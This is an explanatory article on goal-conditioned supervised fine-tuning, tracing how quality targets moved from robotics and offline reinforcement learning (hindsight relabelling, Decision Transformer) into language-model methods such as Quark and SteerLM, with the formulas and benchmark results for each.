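# Goal-conditioned supervised fine-tuning of language models from quality targets

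## What problem is a stated quality target meant to solve?

Goal-conditioned supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on answers that already have scores. The trainer adds each answer's score to its prompt, as though someone had asked for that score, and trains the model to reproduce the answer. When the model is in use, the prompt specifies a high score. The *quality target* is this statement of the score an answer should reach, written in ordinary words or as a special symbol. The technique grew out of robotics and research on learning from recorded behaviour. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to toxic text, computer code and product recommendations. The argument for it is that older training methods make poor use of a common kind of data.

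### Language models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt $x$, it gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

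$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ means the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. If the model gives the first token of a two-token answer probability 0.5 and then gives the second 0.2, the answer has probability 0.1. For each prompt, a language model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, and fine-tuning moves probability from some answers to others.

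Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this in the plainest way. The trainer collects prompts together with answers worth copying, and changes $\theta$ so that those answers become more probable. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and trained GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. For $N$ examples the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

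$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\big(y^{(n)} \mid x^{(n)}\big)$$

where $y^{(n)}$ is the answer given for the $n$-th prompt, $x^{(n)}$. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over them, and each token makes its own contribution to the loss. A token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing. A token at 0.5 adds about 0.7 and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the pressure falls on whatever the model finds unlikely. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write the same loss as an average over "expert demonstrations", and the word "expert" carries an assumption: every answer in the set deserves copying. The formula has no place for a score.

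The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, makes the consequence precise. For distributions $q$ and $p$ over answers it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{y} q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ is the average, over answers drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under $q$ to its probability under $p$. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Swapping $q$ and $p$ can change the result. For example, if only two answers are possible, and $q$ gives each of them 0.5 while $p$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ is about 0.51 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is about 0.37.

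Let $q$ be the distribution of answers in the training set. Li and colleagues write the SFT loss as a constant plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, averaged over the prompts. The constant depends only on the data, so the only way to lower the loss is to bring the model closer to $q$. A model that fits $q$ perfectly produces good and bad answers in the same proportions as the training set. That is roughly what the trainer wants when the training set is 13,000 answers from paid and screened writers, but usually not when it is a model's own output.

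### Thousands of answers, one score each

Much of the work on scored answers uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to gain reward. The *policy*, the rule that picks actions, is the language model. An *action* is the choice of one token, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The *trajectory*, the full run of actions, is the answer, and the *reward* is its score. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", in which the model receives a prompt, responds and gets one reward, and the episode ends. That single reward does not indicate which tokens raised or lowered it.

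For example, Li and colleagues built a toxicity dataset from 85,000 prompts, taken from a collection designed to draw toxic text out of language models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with about four billion parameters, wrote one answer to each prompt, and an automatic rater, the Perspective API, scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is the least toxic, three answers to different prompts might score 0.97, 0.81 and 0.35.

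Scores of this kind are *graded feedback*, meaning a number or an ordered rating attached to a single answer. They contain more information than a verdict of good or bad, since they record both that 0.97 is better than 0.81 and the size of the gap. Unlike a comparison, they don't include how a different answer to the same prompt would have done. Ordinary records often have this form, such as the shopping data that Li and colleagues used for recommendations, where each training example holds one customer's rating of one item, from 1 to 5.

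The trainer wants a model whose answers score about 0.97 or higher. Plain SFT on the full dataset would train the model to imitate all three answers equally, including the one that scored 0.35.

### What the usual methods do with the scores

The simplest remedy is *filtered SFT*, in which the trainer discards answers that score below a cutoff and runs ordinary SFT on the rest. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe training on curated or filtered data as the predominant form of SFT. For their SFT baseline on toxicity, Li and colleagues kept the best-scoring quarter, about 21,000 of 85,000 answers.

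If fine-tuning keeps only answers that score above 0.80, it treats an answer scored 0.97 and one scored 0.81 exactly alike. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case in which every retained answer has a reward of +1. An answer scored 0.35 is discarded, along with anything the model might have learned from it about what to avoid. A stricter cutoff leaves better answers but fewer of them. Some prompts also tend to produce worse answers than others, so a single cutoff for all prompts probably selects easy prompts as much as good answers, and gives the model the least practice where it is most likely to go wrong.

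Reinforcement learning uses the score but sets the old answers aside. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between sampling fresh behaviour from the current policy and adjusting the policy so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable. A clipping rule removes the gain from moving an action's probability more than about 20 per cent away from its value at the last round of sampling. Without some limit of this kind, the updates became unstable. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

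For language models someone has to score the fresh answers. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, trained a *reward model* to predict those rankings, and let it grade whatever the language model wrote during PPO. The objective in such training is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

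where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Here the KL divergence averages over the model's own answers, whereas in SFT it averages over the answers in the data. It therefore grows when the model favours answers that the frozen copy would rarely give.

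PPO is a form of *online training*, which collects and scores new answers as the model changes. *Offline training*, such as filtered SFT, uses a fixed set of scored answers. When Li and colleagues compared the two methods on the same hardware, PPO took longer. On the toxicity task, it took 12.9 hours, against 7.6 for filtered SFT. On code, where each new program has to run in a sandbox before it can be scored, PPO took 24.5 hours and filtered SFT took 11.6.

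PPO also did better on both tasks, as is common. Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examined several explanations for the advantage of online training and found most support for the explanation that checking an answer is easier than writing one. When checking is easier, a fairly simple reward model can capture what makes an answer good, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that are best by some simple standard.

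A roughly twofold difference in training time is inconvenient but not prohibitive. The need for a scorer is a harder constraint. In the toxicity example, an automatic rater can grade any text, so staying offline is a choice. The data stand in for cases where there is no choice, such as a shop that cannot ask last year's customer to rate an album she never bought.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and showed that under a standard model of human preferences a trainer can reach its solution with an ordinary loss on a fixed dataset. Each example is a prompt with two answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and contributes

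$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the frozen model as the baseline for both.

DPO cannot use the three answers in the example because it needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, and each of these belongs to a different prompt. To include DPO in their comparison, Li and colleagues had to generate five answers to every toxicity prompt and pair those whose scores were furthest apart. This takes extra sampling and a scorer, which an offline method is supposed to avoid. For recommendations, the usual workaround is to pick another item from the catalogue and treat it as rejected, though the customer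 may never have seen it. Even with pairs, the loss depends only on which answer won, not on the size of the score gap, so a gap of 0.6 counts the same as a gap of 0.02.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) to learn from individual answers labelled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. It needs only one answer per prompt. The loss raises the model's probability of desirable answers and lowers that of undesirable ones, again relative to a frozen copy, and this effect weakens for answers that are already very easy or very hard for the model. When a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on the OpenAssistant conversations with only one answer kept per prompt, KTO still beat DPO, despite a 72 per cent reduction in data.

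KTO can therefore use data like that in the example, and unlike filtered SFT it makes some use of the answer scored 0.35. But someone has to choose a cutoff score to separate desirable answers from undesirable ones. Li and colleagues used the same cutoff as for filtered SFT, keeping the top quarter as desirable, so an answer just below it gets the same label as the most toxic text in the data. They write that KTO relies strictly on binary labels, which is true of the method as people normally run it. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues, who introduced KTO, suggest giving more weight to examples with extreme scores when scores are available, which would recover part of the grading that binary labels discard.

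### Two ways to keep the grade

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes three ways of turning reinforcement learning into imitation: filtering the data, weighting it, or conditioning on the reward. All three work offline with one scored answer per prompt, and *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compares them for robots using the same quality scores. Filtering uses each score only to decide whether to keep an example, so it loses more of the score's information than weighting or conditioning does.

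*Reward-weighted imitation* multiplies each example's loss by a number that depends on its score, so the answer scored 0.97 influences the model more than the one scored 0.81.

Conditioning weights every example equally and writes its score into the prompt as a quality target. An answer that scored 0.35 then becomes a correct response to a request for a poor answer, and the trainer can request better answers after training.

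## How did robotics and offline reinforcement learning turn reaching a goal into supervised learning?

The idea of treating a poor result as a correct response to a different request comes from robotics, where the request was a location instead of a score. Suppose a robot arm has to put a puck on a particular spot. The simplest reward is −1 at every time step until the puck is there. An untrained arm almost never succeeds, so nearly every attempt gets the same total reward, and reinforcement learning has almost no signal for telling good actions from bad ones.

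Engineers can write a more informative reward by hand, such as one that rises as the puck gets closer, but this takes skill. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) mentions a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to balance five fairly complicated terms in the reward. The researchers also built a toy problem to isolate the difficulty of learning without such a reward. It starts with a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a learner would practically never see a success. Deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, solved the problem only up to 13 bits. After the researchers changed how the algorithm used its failures, it solved rows of up to 50 bits.

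### Turning a miss into a demonstration

The change was *hindsight relabelling*, which replaces the goal that someone intended with the outcome that occurred. Suppose the arm receives the goal "puck at A" and the puck stops at B. The original record is a failure:

- goal A, these movements, puck at B: target missed.

The relabelled record keeps the movements and changes the goal:

- goal B, these movements, puck at B: target reached.

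The relabelled record is as accurate as the original because the goal affects only which movements the arm makes. The same movements would have sent the puck to B under any goal. Since every attempt ends somewhere, relabelling turns each one into a success at reaching some goal, and the learner finally receives rewards that differ.

Andrychowicz and colleagues kept both versions of each record and trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and pick up an object and hold it at a point in the air. Policies trained in simulation also worked on a physical arm. Relabelling gave them better data, but they still used a reinforcement learning algorithm to learn from it. The algorithm estimated a *value function*, a prediction of how much reward will follow from each action, and adjusted the policy to choose actions with higher predicted reward.

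### Act, relabel, imitate, repeat

If the movements that ended at B are a correct demonstration of reaching B, a robot can simply copy them, and nobody has to estimate a value function. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, built a method on this observation and named it *goal-conditioned supervised learning* (GCSL). It repeats four steps:

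1. Pick a goal $g$ and run the current policy for $T$ steps with that goal as an input.
2. Relabel the run. For any two moments $t$ and $t+h$, the state $s_{t+h}$ becomes the goal, and the action $a_t$ becomes the correct answer to "you are in state $s_t$; reach $s_{t+h}$ in $h$ steps".
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train the policy to make the recorded actions more probable.
4. Collect new runs with the improved policy.

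Relabelling a run of $T$ steps yields $T(T-1)/2$ examples, or 1,225 for a run of 50 steps. The policy imitates all of them with equal weight, including those from its worst early runs.

In a simplified version that uses only the final state $s_T$ as the new goal, training maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{GCSL}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\; g = s_T,\; h = T-t\big)\right]$$

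where $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is a recorded run and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that produced it. This is the objective of supervised fine-tuning with actions in place of tokens and one extra input, the goal.

The robot's owner cares about something else, namely how often the robot reaches the goals she gives it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[P_\pi(s_T = g)\big]$$

GCSL never trains on this quantity directly, since it learns from the goals that the robot happened to reach. Ghosh and colleagues connect the two with a lower bound:

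$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\mathrm{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C$$

Here $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $\pi$, and $\alpha$ is the largest gap in any situation between the new and old policies' action probabilities. If the new policy stays close to the old one, better imitation raises a lower bound on the true success rate.

The guaranteed success rate can be very low. With 50 steps and $\alpha = 0.01$, the subtracted term is already 0.98, and a success rate cannot exceed 1. For long tasks, the bound is therefore informative only if the policy changes very little between rounds of data collection. Relabelling loosens the bound further when the robot misses most of its targets and its misses look very different from its hits, as is usual early in training. Raising the bound also does not guarantee that the actual success rate will rise.

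A second theorem covers training on a fixed set of runs, which is closer to fine-tuning a language model on logged answers. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the policy that collected the data gave every action a nonzero probability in every state, then the policy that maximises the GCSL objective also maximises the success rate. A policy whose action probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of that optimum everywhere has a success rate less than $\epsilon T$ below the maximum, where $\epsilon T$ is 0.5 if $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$. Real data rarely meet both conditions, and *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines how such methods fail when outcomes depend on chance. Neither theorem guarantees a direct route, because the objective counts only whether the robot is at the goal when time runs out.

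### From places to scores

In the same month, December 2019, two other papers applied the trick to rewards. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving the policy rewards as an input instead of training it to predict them. The input is a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time". To make training examples, a program takes any stretch of past behaviour, totals the reward and time, and records those two numbers as the command that the behaviour carried out. A single run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches.

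Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, likewise used the reward each recorded run earned as the policy's input. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) shows how closely these methods are related. Removing the time limit from the command in upside-down reinforcement learning leaves a reward-conditioned policy, and removing the reward as well leaves *behavioural cloning*, the robotics name for plain imitation.

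Moving from places to scores makes the problem harder in one respect. Learning to get the puck to B is useful in itself because the robot's owner may want it there tomorrow, but hardly anyone wants a score of 0.35. Low-scoring examples are useful only if they help the policy when it is given a high score as its command, where examples are scarcest. Schmidhuber's design depends heavily on this kind of generalisation, since one command he suggests is twice the highest reward ever achieved. His agent keeps acting and adds each new result to its training data, which can correct it when a command was unrealistic, but a policy trained offline gets no such correction.

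### Return-to-go

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, carried the idea over to the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and trained it on fixed datasets. Their command is the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

Take a run of three steps with rewards 2, 0 and 3. The return-to-go is 5 before the first action, 3 before the second and 3 before the third. The run becomes the sequence

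$$(5, s_1, a_1,\; 3, s_2, a_2,\; 3, s_3, a_3)$$

and the network learns to predict each action from everything before it. Training it to predict the states and returns as well brought no improvement.

To use the trained network, an operator supplies the starting state and a target total reward, say 5. If the first action earns 1, the program subtracts it and the next target is 4, rather than the 3 it would have been if the action had earned 2.

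If the rewards are 0, 0 and 5, the return-to-go is 5 at every step. It is also constant when a language model's answer receives one score at the end, so a single quality target at the start of the prompt is enough. Chen and colleagues tested this case by withholding all reward until the last step of a simulated hopping-robot task. On one dataset, their method scored 107.3, compared with 107.6 under ordinary rewards. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading value-based method for offline data, fell from 111.0 to 9.0.

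With ordinary rewards, conditioning was competitive with value-based methods on a set of simulated robot tasks, but it did not clearly beat them. Over nine combinations of robot and dataset, Chen and colleagues reported an average of 74.7 for Decision Transformer and 63.9 for CQL, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) lists the same average for Decision Transformer on the same nine combinations, but 77.6 for CQL.

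Chen and colleagues also tested whether their network did more than imitate the best runs. They compared it with behavioural cloning on all the data and on only the top 10 per cent, which is the counterpart of filtered supervised fine-tuning.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Imitating the top 10% | Imitating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, average | 56.1 | 56.7 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 138.9 |
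| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

On the robot tasks, where data were plentiful, filtering did as well as conditioning on a target. On the four Atari games, the researchers used only 1 per cent of the available data, and keeping only a tenth of that left too little to learn from. Much of conditioning's advantage on Atari came from using all the data, since imitating all of it without a target also beat filtering by a wide margin. Adding the target improved scores further in Breakout and Pong but not in Qbert, and the Breakout score varied considerably across only three training runs. For scored answers from a language model, this suggests that conditioning helps most when a strict filter would leave little data.

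The network also followed targets in the middle of the range. Achieved returns rose with requested returns on every task, and on Pong and two of the robot tasks the two matched almost exactly. This is evidence that the network had learned what the requested return meant.

Janner and colleagues published their *Trajectory Transformer* at about the same time. It learns to predict whole runs, including states, actions and rewards, and it chooses actions by *beam search*, which extends several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most promising. To make a robot reach a place, they put the desired final state at the front of the sequence, where every later prediction can draw on it. A quality target has the same position in a prompt. To get high rewards, they planned with the learned model instead of conditioning on a score. The network predicts the return-to-go of each candidate, and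 the search keeps the candidates with the highest totals.

Li and colleagues nevertheless cite Trajectory Transformer and Quark, a 2022 language-model method, as precedents for their own. From both they take the practice of sorting scores into bins that each hold the same number of examples. Janner and colleagues had compared these equal-frequency bins with equal-width bins for all the numbers in their sequences. The two usually performed alike, but on one dataset with a wide range of velocities, equal-frequency bins scored 95.0 and equal-width bins 40.8.

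### Which design choices matter

By 2021 researchers disagreed about why these methods worked. Kumar and colleagues' results suggested that conditioning also needed weighting, while Chen and colleagues credited the transformer and its long memory. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) put these methods into one framework, *reinforcement learning via supervised learning*, and tested their components separately on simulated navigation, locomotion and manipulation. In this framework, the policy is trained to maximise the likelihood of each recorded action given the state and some outcome $\omega$ of the run, which can be a place reached later or an average future reward.

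A plain two-layer network, trained without weighting the examples, was competitive with the more complex methods in every group of tasks, though it needed careful tuning. The best networks were generally larger than those usual in imitation learning. Emmons and colleagues give the plausible explanation that a conditioned policy must be able to carry out every command, so it has to represent bad behaviour as well as good. They conjecture that weighting helped in earlier work because it let a small network use its limited capacity on the better examples. If so, weighting should matter less for a language model with billions of parameters.

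These results do not settle whether a policy benefits from memory of earlier steps, because Emmons and colleagues used tasks in which the current state contains most of what a policy needs. In the Atari game Pong, Chen and colleagues found that their network's score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 when it received only the latest step.

Regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, had no consistent effect. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training helped on a small set of human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen but hurt on a large set of locomotion data. The loss on held-out data was only loosely related to the policy's performance, so the researchers could not rely on it to choose settings. Tuning such a method therefore requires running the policy and scoring the results, which weakens the claim that the method needs only a fixed dataset.

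Results depended heavily on which outcome the policy was conditioned on. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and gets a reward only at the exit. Decision Transformer, conditioned on reward, scored zero on four of the five maze datasets that Janner and colleagues list. Emmons and colleagues conditioned their policy on the exit's location instead and report that it beat every method based on dynamic programming in their comparison. A location contains information about what to do, whereas "total reward 1" only describes success. Choosing such a target requires someone to know what the reward depends on. Li and colleagues' plain-language targets, which explain what the score measures, are perhaps a small step in the same direction.

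McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) had already used words as the condition in a simpler setting, a two-dimensional grid world. In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, they modified Decision Transformer to condition on English comments, which a program generated whenever an action broke a rule or completed part of the task. Training with these comments, either instead of the return-to-go or alongside it, improved performance on unfamiliar tasks.

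Emmons and colleagues also found that conditioned imitation did worse than value-based methods on data from random behaviour. A related difficulty is joining the first half of one recorded run to the second half of another, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the central limitation of return-conditioned models.

### Asking for at least a given score

In most of this work, the command specifies an exact outcome, such as a return of 5, though a user who asks for 5 would normally be glad to get 6. Schmidhuber's 2019 paper already included the command "obtain more than this reward", which the policy receives as the usual number plus a switch set to 1. A program creates training examples by labelling past behaviour with a fraction of the reward it earned, such as a half, three quarters or seven eighths. A run that earned 8 then becomes an example of "more than 4", "more than 6" and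 "more than 7".

Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network can learn such commands in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Each command had three parts: a return $d$, a time limit $h$, and a switch $m$ that meant "less than $d$" at −1, "exactly $d$" at 0 and "more than $d$" at 1. They paired recorded episodes at random and set the switch by which had the higher return, instead of choosing fractions. Pairing produces far more distinct training examples from the same episodes.

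The first test used six levers, where lever 1 always gives a reward of 1, lever 2 gives 2, and so on. With the switch at "exactly", the trained policy mostly chose the lever that gave the requested reward. With "less than", it favoured the lever just below, and with "more than", it chose lever 6, which gives the highest reward. The second test was CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the command "more than $d$" mostly produced returns only slightly above $d$.

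Both responses are correct. A command for more than 3 allows levers 4, 5 and 6. A policy that had seen each lever equally often and imitated faithfully would pull each of the three a third of the time and earn 5 on average. The command sets a minimum, and how far the return exceeds it depends on the training data. Ashley and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In the lever test they kept only the latest 100 episodes, which increasingly had high returns as training went on. In CartPole they kept every episode, and "more than" examples became a shrinking share of the training samples.

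Li and colleagues acknowledge that these commands share the principle behind their own *threshold targets*, which set a minimum score for a language model's answer. They sort answers into five score bands by default, and an answer in the third band can be used to demonstrate reaching the first, second and third thresholds. Unlike Ashley and colleagues, they write the threshold as an instruction in plain language, train on a fixed dataset, and drop the lowest thresholds. Ashley and colleagues trained online, on two very small problems, and tested only whether a policy could learn to obey "more than" commands. They did not test whether these commands led to better final performance than exact ones.

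## How did scores enter the prompts of language models?

While researchers in reinforcement learning were training agents to obey commands for reward, others were putting labels in front of text to control what a language model wrote. At the software company Salesforce, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. Each training sequence began with a *control code* that named the kind of text, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews". The loss is the usual one with the code $c$ as an extra input:

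$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

The user picks a code when generating text, and the same opening words continue differently under different codes. After "A knife", the model generated text about a stabbing with the "Horror" code and about a satisfied customer with the "Reviews" code.

The codes took almost no effort to create because they came from the structure of the data. Amazon reviews include a star rating, so a user could write "Rating: 5.0" after the "Reviews" code and get praise for a hair product, or "Rating: 1.0" and get a complaint about a flimsy case. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used high and low ratings to make CTRL write positive and negative text. However, the rating measured a customer's opinion of a product, and a one-star review can be well written. For the number to serve as a quality target, someone had to score the text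 itself.

### Quark: a token for each fifth of the scores

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, took control codes from CTRL, conditioning on reward from Decision Transformer, and the KL penalty from earlier work with PPO. Their method needs a language model, a set of prompts and a program that can score any answer. It works as follows:

1. Sample an answer to each prompt from the original model, score it, and put it in a pool.
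2. Sort the pool by score and cut it into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own *reward token*, from $r_1$ for the worst fifth to $r_5$ for the best.
3. Train the model to reproduce each answer when its prompt includes the token of the answer's group.
4. Sample new answers with $r_5$ in the prompt, score them, add them to the pool and go back to step 2.

With $K$ groups, $\mathcal{D}^k$ for the answers in group $k$, and $p_0$ for the original model, step 3 maximises

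$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid r_k, x) - \beta\, P_k(x,y)\Big]$$

where $|\mathcal{D}^k|$ is the number of answers in group $k$ and

$$P_k(x,y) = \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid r_k, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The logarithm is the term from supervised fine-tuning with a reward token in the prompt, and every group has equal weight. $P_k$ is a penalty with default strength $\beta = 0.05$. At each position, it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary and averages the results, weighted by the original model's probabilities, so it grows when the new model gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the original. The penalty in PPO is an average weighted by the new model's probabilities instead.

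Quark follows the same loop as goal-conditioned supervised learning for robots, but the goal is a score band instead of a location. Its reward tokens are *interval targets*, which means each one indicates the band an answer fell in. The bands move during training because the program sorts the whole pool of answers again every round. An answer that scored 0.90 might start in the top fifth and drop to a lower band once the model often reaches 0.95.

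Lu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-large with 85,000 training prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the collection that Li and colleagues later used. The Perspective API supplied the scores. Each model generated 25 answers to each of 10,000 non-toxic test prompts. *Average maximum toxicity* is the mean, over prompts, of the highest score among the 25 answers. *Toxic probability* is the share of prompts with at least one answer scored above 0.5. The last column gives perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, a rough measure of fluency that is lower for more predictable text.

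| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large, untuned | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

The untuned model wrote something toxic for about half of the prompts, and Quark did so for about one in 29. PPO achieved most of the same reduction, so the evidence that Quark works is stronger than the evidence that it beats PPO. The Perspective API also provided both the training reward and the test scores. When human raters compared the two methods' answers to these prompts, they judged each method's answer less toxic 12 per cent of the time. On prompts for short stories, which neither method had trained on, they judged Quark's answer less toxic 15 per cent of the time and PPO's 8 per cent.

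The method also worked for other rewards. Quark continued 46.6 per cent of negative prompts positively, compared with 43.1 per cent for PPO and 18.9 per cent for CTRL using its review ratings. On repetitive text, Quark did worse than *unlikelihood training*, which directly lowers the probability of repeated words, but combining the two worked better than either alone.

Lu and colleagues then tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. On a separate set of validation prompts, the full method scored 0.194 for average maximum toxicity and 0.035 for toxic probability. When new answers came from the original GPT-2 in every round instead of from the improving model, the scores rose to 0.291 and 0.183. This is close to offline training, since the answers no longer depend on what the model has learned. The method therefore kept much of its benefit without online sampling, but about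 five times as many prompts led to toxic answers.

Another variant was trained on only the best fifth of the pool. Toxicity fell further, to 0.115, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of answers. If so, the lower groups helped by giving the model more text to learn from, even though nobody would request them. A version trained on the best fifth without reward tokens lowered toxicity only to 0.263. The gap between these two variants is hard to explain, since a token that appears in every training example does not distinguish one example from another.

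Separate tokens also let a developer delete the entries for the toxic groups before releasing the model, because each token, unlike a target written in ordinary words, has its own entry in the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues expect deleting them to make toxic text less likely, but not to rule it out.

### SteerLM: several scores at once

Quark reduces an answer to one number, which can't show that a joke is both funny and offensive. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023) puts seven scores in the prompt, each from 0 to 9, for quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness. The target is written as a line of text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9" followed by the other four attributes.

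The training has four steps. First, a model learns to predict the seven scores from a prompt and an answer, using 48,800 conversations from OpenAssistant that people had rated. Second, this predictor labels the training data, which include another 348,600 conversations without such ratings. Third, a fresh language model learns to write each answer $y$ from its prompt $x$ and scores $v$, with the loss

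$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Fourth, the trained model writes new answers to requests for quality 9, the predictor scores them, and the model trains on each answer with its predicted score as the quality target. This last step is hindsight relabelling, since an answer requested at quality 9 but scored 6 becomes a training example for quality 6.

Dong and colleagues added these components one at a time to a 43-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 graded each version's answers to 80 questions, and the table shows the total scores as percentages of ChatGPT 3.5's.

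| Training | Per cent of ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| All OpenAssistant data, no scores in the prompt | 79.7 |
| With human scores in the prompt | 96.2 |
| With extra training on the 3,400 best-rated examples | 98.1 |
| With predicted scores instead of human ones | 102.7 |
| With the additional conversations | 103.7 |
| With newly sampled answers | 104.2 |

Writing the human scores into the prompt brought by far the largest gain, 16.5 points, and it needs neither a scoring model nor new answers. Replacing the human scores with predicted ones also helped, probably because some human raters are stricter than others and a single predictor applies one standard. The fourth step, the only one that samples from the model being trained, added half a point. These results suggest that the online part of SteerLM contributed little, although Li and colleagues describe the method as still needing a reward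 model for online updates.

GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters against ChatGPT's 1,193, so the absolute percentages probably overstate the method's quality. Twelve volunteers also ranked SteerLM first, ahead of ChatGPT 3.5 and one other model, but the margin was within the statistical uncertainty.

SteerLM also lets a user turn each attribute up or down. On 100 prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, requests for toxicity 0, 3, 6 and 9 produced average Perspective scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104, on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity rose with each higher setting, but the text was barely toxic even at the maximum, so the requested number was a poor guide to how toxic the text would be.

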